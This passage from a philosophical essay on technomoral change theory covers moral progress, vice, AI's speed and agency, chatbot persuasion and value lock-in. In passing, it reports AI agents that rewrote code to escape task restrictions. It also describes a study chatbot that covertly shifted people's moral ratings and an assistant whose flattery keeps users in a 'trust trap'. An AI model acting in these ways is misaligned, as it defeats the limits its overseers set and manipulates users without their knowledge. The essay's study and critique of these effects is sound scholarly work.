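Sauer thinks the difficulty of telling moral progress from moral corruption is exaggerated. Sceptics say that if modern Europeans had been born in imperial China, they would have approved of foot binding. Sauer replies that the direction of moral change is often not arbitrary. He knows of no society that gave up slavery and later wanted it back, and he compares the disagreement between earlier and later societies to one between a person who is about to try crystal meth and a person who already has. He adds that past societies were never unanimous. Slaves in the American South did not think slavery was acceptable, and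 neither did many other Southerners.

Sauer's comparison with crystal meth also shows the weakness of the argument. Someone who is still addicted has tried life with and without the drug too, and may prefer life with it. Similarly, a society that had lost a value would not want it back, so its contentment cannot rule out corruption. The point about dissent is more useful, because slaves condemned slavery before abolition and their judgement therefore did not depend on values that abolition later spread.

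### A test of how people changed their minds

Another way to reduce the circularity is to examine how people came to hold their new values. Buchanan and Powell use the term "social moral epistemology" for the study of how well a society's institutions give people true or justified beliefs on matters that affect their moral judgement. They use it to explain moral regression, but it also suggests a way to test technomoral change, by checking whether people changed their minds with accurate information and amid open criticism, or because someone with an interest in the outcome misled or frightened them.

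Eugenics clearly fails this test. In the early twentieth century, eugenicists convinced many people that compulsory sterilisation was a moral duty. They did so by claiming that people with "defective" genes were multiplying fast enough to destroy civilisation, and by comparing those people to sewage in the water supply. An observer can see that the claim was false and the comparison manipulative without first deciding what is wrong with sterilisation. The test also partly specifies what counts as justification, which van de Poel's idea of a justified change in belief leaves open.

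Sauer argues against defining progress by process alone, and criticizes the philosopher Rahel Jaeggi for describing it as a process of learning from experience and solving problems. He points out that the Nazi officials at the Wannsee Conference also learned from experience to solve a problem, which was how to murder millions of people. Conversely, banning thalidomide made things better whether or not anyone got better at solving problems. The Wannsee Conference would fail a test that required accurate beliefs and open criticism, since its victims had no say. But Sauer's general point still holds, because people can reach a bad conclusion by a fair process and a government can impose a good one by force.

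The test is also still partly circular, because it relies on values such as truthfulness and a willingness to hear criticism, which technology might also change. But it relies on fewer values, and these are not usually the ones in dispute. A liberal and a conservative who disagree about chastity can still agree that nobody should win the argument by lying. Passing the test is therefore, at best, evidence that a new moral belief is justified, and failing it is a reason not to treat people's acceptance of the belief as evidence that it is justified.

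Relaxed sexual norms do fairly well. People who took the pill could learn from their own experience what it did. Churches and other critics kept arguing publicly against the new morality, and many people kept the old one. Swierstra even remarks that chastity could perhaps become a moral virtue, rather than a prudent one, only after contraception removed the fear of pregnancy. The result is less favourable for groups that had been subjected to forced sterilisation, because they had good reason to distrust what officials told them about birth control. A religious conservative can also accept that the process was fair and still believe that the outcome was wrong.

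Automated surveillance at work is harder to judge. Suppose software records employees' keystrokes, location and tone of voice, and after ten years most employees see nothing wrong with it. They may have learned that the software prevents accidents and exposes bullying managers. They may also have stopped objecting because objecting was pointless. Buchanan and Powell suggest that people at the bottom of a hierarchy often come to accept norms that serve those at the top, because resisting harms them and is likely to fail.

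The test would therefore be whether employees knew what the software recorded, and whether they could refuse or criticise it without risking their jobs. Their acceptance would be some evidence of moral progress if a trade union had negotiated the system after a trial at a few sites and could still end it, but very little if the employer controlled all the information about the system. The pill raised this problem less often, because most women who took it could also stop. Surveillance can also interfere with the test, since employees who know that software monitors their messages may be less willing to complain in them. An employer or regulator would need to ask employees what they think before the system is in place, and to keep some comparable workplaces free of it.

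Tiribelli (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Moral Progress*, raises a similar worry about the whole of society. She starts from conditions that Buchanan and Powell consider necessary for moral progress, including free expression, contact with other ways of life and a habit of giving reasons. The algorithms behind search engines and social media weaken these conditions by sorting people into like-minded groups, usually to sell advertising. Members then meet fewer challenges to their views. Tiribelli expects them to lose practice in moral reasoning, which she calls "moral reasoning deskilling", and to become more hostile to other groups. The argument is plausible, but it relies on earlier research into online echo chambers and includes no measurements of moral reasoning. Tiribelli also thinks that engineers could redesign the same systems to support moral progress.

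### The neglect of vice

A test of beliefs may miss changes in character. In *The dark side of technomoral life*, Forstenzer, Chubb and Kidd (2026) complain that writers on the ethics of AI rely on a narrow set of concepts, such as autonomy, justice and fairness. They also accuse these writers of "bright siding", which means dwelling on virtue, flourishing and moral progress while paying too little attention to vice and to technology's power to corrupt. They propose a concept of technomoral vice, using examples from universities. The concept draws on the study of epistemic vices, which are failings in how people think and inquire. In an earlier conference paper, *A Vice Framework for AI*, they warned that neglecting these failings could lead people to create systems that corrupt their users and make future workplaces even worse.

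The complaint is only partly fair to technomoral change theory, whose scenarios include pessimistic arguments and do not assume a good outcome. But the theory concentrates on norms and values, which people can state and argue about, and a vice can develop without any change in a person's stated beliefs. A manager who checks a surveillance dashboard every hour may become suspicious of everyone while still sincerely believing in trust. A researcher who lets a chatbot summarise every article may become careless about evidence but keep telling students to read the originals. Neither case creates a controversy, because nobody has proposed a new norm.

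Calling a trait a vice still requires a standard, since the manager may call the same suspicion diligence. But some vices are easier to identify than others. Carelessness about evidence and unwillingness to hear criticism make people worse at judging any moral change, so liberals and conservatives both have reason to count them as corruption.

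## Whether AI's speed and agency set it apart

The objections so far would apply to any technology, but another is specific to AI. Swierstra and his colleagues built their theory on cases such as the pill and the ventilator, and AI may be too different for the theory to fit. If AI only does more of what earlier technologies did, the theory can stay as it is. If AI changes morality in a way that Danaher and Sætra's six mechanisms don't cover, theorists can add a seventh, since Danaher and Sætra never claimed the list was complete. The theory would fail to cover AI only if some feature of AI contradicted one of its assumptions.

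### How long a routine takes to resettle

According to the argument from speed, a disturbed moral routine needs time to resettle, but AI changes so fast that it raises new moral questions before people have settled the old ones, so their routines never resettle.

Some of the research van de Poel reviews supports the premise that values change slowly. The Dutch social psychologist Geert Hofstede claimed that a culture's values take 50 to 100 years to change, unless an extreme outside event intervenes. The political scientist Ronald Inglehart held that people form their values before adulthood and change them little afterwards, so a society's values change mainly as younger generations replace older ones. Van de Poel also cites studies that found faster change. Some repeatedly measured the values Hofstede studied and found that they changed sooner than he had claimed, and others found that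 adults' values changed after migration, a terrorist attack or a financial crisis.

Also, Hofstede and Inglehart studied something broader than a typical moral routine. Inglehart, for example, asked whether people care more about physical security or freedom. According to the theory, broad principles change slowly while their application changes fast. The uncertainty over brain death lasted ten to fifteen years, and doctors resolved it without revising their view of the value of life. So routines do need time, but it may be a decade or two rather than a century.

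### Capability and adoption

AI's capabilities are changing faster than that. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive puzzles, in March 2026, people could solve all of it and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted to OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

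But a test score disturbs few routines until people use the model, or at least expect to. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 16% of American employees used AI at work daily in August 2026, and 53% used it at least a few times a year. A year earlier, the figures were 10% and 45% (Kemp, *AI Use at Work Rises*). In 2023, when Gallup first asked, 21% used AI at least occasionally (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Use has therefore more than doubled in three years, but daily use is 44% in the technology industry and no more than 17% in seven of the ten industries that Gallup tracks. Many users also work much as they did before. Frequent users spent less time searching and writing, but most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort (Kemp, *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work*, 2026).

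The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect this gap between capability and use to last. They distinguish the invention of AI methods from the spread of products that use them, and argue that these products can spread no faster than people and institutions change their habits. Factory owners, for instance, took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their factories around it. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, moral routines may have about as long to adjust to AI as they had with earlier technologies.

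William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could soon do enough research to produce a century of technological progress within a decade. Human deliberation would not speed up to match, so people would face many disruptive inventions at once, with a tenth of the time their predecessors had to debate each one.

Gallup's figures fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account so far, but they do not refute MacAskill and Moorhouse. AI that automated research could produce new drugs and weapons even if most office workers rarely opened a chatbot. The share of people who use a technology is also a poor measure of how much it disrupts morality. Few people have been on a ventilator, yet it changed the definition of death for everyone. The pace of new models is an equally poor measure because it overstates the disruption, since many of them raise an old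 question again. A teacher who has decided whether pupils may use a chatbot for their essays does not have to start over whenever a company releases a better one.

Speed is therefore a difference of degree. The theory already allows for controversies that stay unresolved, and ciclosporin unsettled the new routine around brain death soon after doctors had accepted it. If MacAskill and Moorhouse's forecast came true, the theory could still describe what was happening, but its practical methods would work less well. Writing a technomoral scenario and discussing it with the public takes months or years, and faster change would shorten the time between when it is too early to predict a technology's effects and when it is too late to control them (the Collingridge dilemma).

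### Machines that argue and act

The argument from agency is more fundamental because it concerns what the theory takes a technology to be. Danaher and Sætra treat technologies as "material artifacts created by humans to assist with means-ends processes", though they add that some may later take on a life of their own. Van de Poel holds that "only individual agents can act", which excludes technologies. Swierstra relies on the same division when he says that technology provokes moral change but humans devise the answers.

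A chatbot can argue with its user about right and wrong, whereas a ventilator could not take part in the debate about death. An AI agent can also carry out a long task from a short instruction and choose the steps itself. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, mention agents that rewrote code to get round the limits of their task. A few companies choose the values built into these systems, which have hundreds of millions of users.

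In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot's arguments can change moral judgements. They recruited 54 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and excluded one for incomplete data. In each of eight rounds, participants read a short scenario, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, and rated from 1 to 9 how immoral the act was and how much punishment it deserved. They then talked with a chatbot for five minutes, speaking aloud in Chinese and reading its replies, and rated the scenario again.

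In four of the rounds the chatbot discussed the scenario and secretly tried to change the immorality rating. If the participant had given more than 5, it argued for leniency, for instance by raising the pressures on the wrongdoer. If the rating was below 5, it argued for strictness, perhaps by pointing to foreseeable harm. At exactly 5 it chose a direction at random. In the other four rounds a control chatbot made conversation about neutral topics, such as whether cats or dogs are better. After 14 to 16 days, 47 of the participants rated the scenarios once more. Their average immorality ratings were:

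| What the chatbot did | Participants | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about neutral topics | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Both kinds of persuasion produced statistically significant changes in ratings that were still present two weeks later, while the control ratings did not change significantly. Teng and colleagues conclude that the effect grew over the two weeks, but the later ratings did not differ significantly from those taken just after the conversation.

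The effect sizes that Teng and colleagues report also look too large. Cohen's *d* expresses an average change as a multiple of its standard deviation. For strictness, they report a *d* of 1.58 just after the conversation and 2.27 at follow-up (2.07 in the abstract). For leniency, they report 0.83 and 1.05. The paper's own averages and significance levels imply about 0.8 and 0.65 for strictness and about 0.6 at both times for leniency. Teng and colleagues appear to have reported the standard deviations instead of *d*. The corrected effects are still respectable for a five-minute conversation.

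The effect on punishment ratings was weaker. They moved slightly in the chatbot's direction at first, but two weeks later they no longer differed overall from the control condition. Teng and colleagues infer that participants did not notice the attempt to influence them, because they found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, since people can notice that a chatbot is trying to persuade them and still like it.

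The chatbot also always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway when people repeat them. To check for this, Teng and colleagues compared persuaded ratings with control ratings that had started on the same side of the midpoint, and they still found an immediate effect. Over the following two weeks, however, the high control ratings also fell, so part of the lasting difference may be drift.

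The study included no human persuader, so it does not show that a chatbot persuades better than a person would. It also does not quite show a change in "moral values". Teng and colleagues chose scenarios that an earlier group had found moderately wrong, and a participant could judge the manager less harshly without thinking any better of favouritism.

The study suggests an addition to technomoral change theory rather than a contradiction of it. The researchers chose the chatbot's aim and wrote its instructions, so it was still an artefact serving human ends. But it changed people's judgements by giving them reasons and answering their objections, which an ultrasound image shown to parents can't do. Danaher and Sætra could classify this under perception, but persuasion should probably be a separate mechanism. Its risks are also different, because whoever sets a chatbot's aim can hide it, and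 opinions formed under a hidden aim would fail the test of how people changed their minds.

### Who acts when an AI agent acts

Defenders of the theory can accommodate systems that act in several ways, one of which comes from Verbeek. Danaher and Sætra quote him as saying that a person and a technology in use form a "composite" moral agency, in which the technology plays an active but not a final role. On this view, humans never made moral decisions alone, and AI only increases the machine's share. This reply works well for someone who consults a chatbot and then decides, but less well for someone who gives an agent one sentence of instructions and sees only the result, because the human part of the composite is then very small.

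Danaher and Sætra can also point out that their mechanism of new relationships already includes relationships with AI. They note that Danaher has argued these can be as valuable as human relationships, while Sætra thinks a robot's love would be deficient because it would rest on power and convenience rather than mutual respect. This mechanism explains how people might come to feel obligations towards an AI system, but not what happens to everyone else when the system acts on its user's behalf.

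The most direct reply is that the agent's conduct traces back to the people who trained it and the person who instructed it. Van de Poel's account of unintended results allows for this. The reply seems sound as an explanation, but it helps less in deciding whom to blame. Ranisch and Salloch expect that when several agents work together in a hospital, no single person or system will be clearly accountable for a mistake.

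Van de Poel's own criterion also makes it difficult to deny that AI systems act. He describes acting as behaving in a way that other humans can understand as meaningful. An AI agent that rewrites code to escape a restriction seems to meet this description, because an observer can see why it did so. To exclude it, van de Poel would need a further condition, such as consciousness, and philosophers disagree about whether agency requires that. Ranisch and Salloch favour treating agency as a matter of degree, which depends on factors such as how well a system plans and how long it works without help. Proponents of the theory could adopt this view with a modest change to the theory. They would have to give up the claim that only people act, but could keep the claim that people's responses decide what becomes of a moral routine, at least while people still make most of the decisions.

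### Agentic AI in medicine

Ranisch and Salloch give the fullest defence of applying the theory to AI that acts. They consider networks of agents that might order tests, adjust doses and coordinate a patient's care, and use Danaher and Sætra's taxonomy to examine the effects on doctors and patients.

Some effects follow the pattern of older cases. If agents become better than doctors at diagnosis, a doctor who does not use them may seem negligent, so a new ability would again create a new obligation. Doctors might spend their time supervising agents as they now supervise junior colleagues, and patients might have to give up some privacy to get good care. Other effects are less familiar. The relationship between patient and doctor could expand to include several agents, some representing a clinic or an insurer, with another agent settling conflicts between them. Patients used to a machine's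 constant availability may expect the same of their doctors, and may come to see empathy as a technical performance.

Ranisch and Salloch also separate changes that are inherent in a technology from those that depend on how people use it. If nobody can explain a system's recommendation, the patient cannot give properly informed consent, however carefully the hospital introduces the system. By contrast, accurate AI might make people less tolerant of doctors' errors, or more tolerant by reminding them that machines err too. This distinction is more useful to a hospital than a general warning that morality may change, because designers can influence the changes that depend on use, while inherent changes may be a reason not to introduce the system at all.

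The article is an incomplete defence of the theory, though. It shows that the taxonomy can classify the effects of agentic AI, but such broad categories could classify the effects of almost anything. Ranisch and Salloch call their method "informed speculation" and acknowledge that hospitals have tested few networks of AI agents. The taxonomy also fits the newest part of the technology least well, because it describes how people relate to one another and to machines but has no category for agents that negotiate with one another over a patient's treatment.

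### Values that stop changing

Technomoral change theorists usually worry that a technology will change people's values before anyone can judge the change, but AI could also keep values from changing. Kenward and Sinclair (2021) argue in *Machine morality, moral progress, and the looming environmental disaster* that machines that make or advise on moral decisions will "calcify" the norms of their time. People trust systems whose judgements match their own, so companies have a commercial reason to build in the values that most users already hold. Users then hand decisions to the machines, much as some non-religious Jews ask a rabbi to settle a medical dilemma. Reformers, who have usually made moral progress by winning over a reluctant majority, would have fewer chances to persuade people.

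Kenward and Sinclair object to the obvious remedy, giving machines better values, because engineers have no democratic mandate to choose those values and because people would resent moral advice from a machine that seemed to claim moral superiority. Teng and colleagues' results don't address the question of mandate, but they count somewhat against the prediction of resentment, since participants moved towards stricter judgements as well as milder ones. However, the chatbot in that study presented itself as neutral, and one that openly preached might provoke more resentment.

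*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes how beliefs could become fixed even if no company intended it. In its mathematical model, people estimate an unknown quantity from their own imperfect observations. An AI system pools their estimates and reports the result to everyone. People treat the report as independent evidence, although it already includes their own estimates, so they count those estimates twice and become overconfident. The AI then incorporates their overconfidence into what it reports back to them.

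The outcome depends on how much the people and the AI trust each other. Let *N* be the number of people plus the AI, *λ*₁ the weight the AI gives each person's belief, and *λ*₂ the weight each person gives the AI's. Everyone eventually reaches the truth if (*N* − 1)*λ*₁*λ*₂ is 1 or less, but the group becomes confident in something false if it is more than 1. With 100 people, this happens when both weights are only slightly above 0.1. However, the model leaves out conversation between people, and it concerns a quantity with a correct value, which moral questions may not have.

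Qiu and colleagues also looked for signs of the loop in about 840,000 real conversations with ChatGPT models, measuring the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Variety fell over the year among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5-turbo. On their main measure, the trend turned downwards at each of three dates when a new version replaced an old one. They call this evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. The topics people raise with a chatbot are also an uncertain guide to their beliefs.

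A similar loop could form between an assistant and a single user. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a "trust trap", in which an assistant matches its user's values so well that the user relies on it more and more, and its influence then holds the user to the preferences it learned earlier. Flattery from the assistant makes the trap harder to notice because it hides any disagreement.

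But building today's values into AI does not guarantee that they will last. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) models AI that stops its users from acting selfishly. This makes the users' promises credible, so people who are willing to cooperate if others do can safely cooperate with them. But selfish people profit more from the arrangement, so the share of cooperators falls over time, and eventually nobody wants the AI. The result can differ if people can refuse to deal with one another. Like the trust trap, this result is theoretical, and nobody has yet observed either in a real population.

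The theory allows for technologies that preserve a norm. Danaher and Sætra mention that camera phones make it riskier for a girl in a religious community to break its rules in private. But the theory's cycle begins when something disturbs a routine, and lock-in would not disturb any, so researchers who look for controversies would miss it. Developers could try to prevent lock-in by regularly retraining their models on what users now think. But if Qiu and colleagues are right about the loop, some of what users now think will have come from the previous model, so developers would also need to ask people who seldom use these models.
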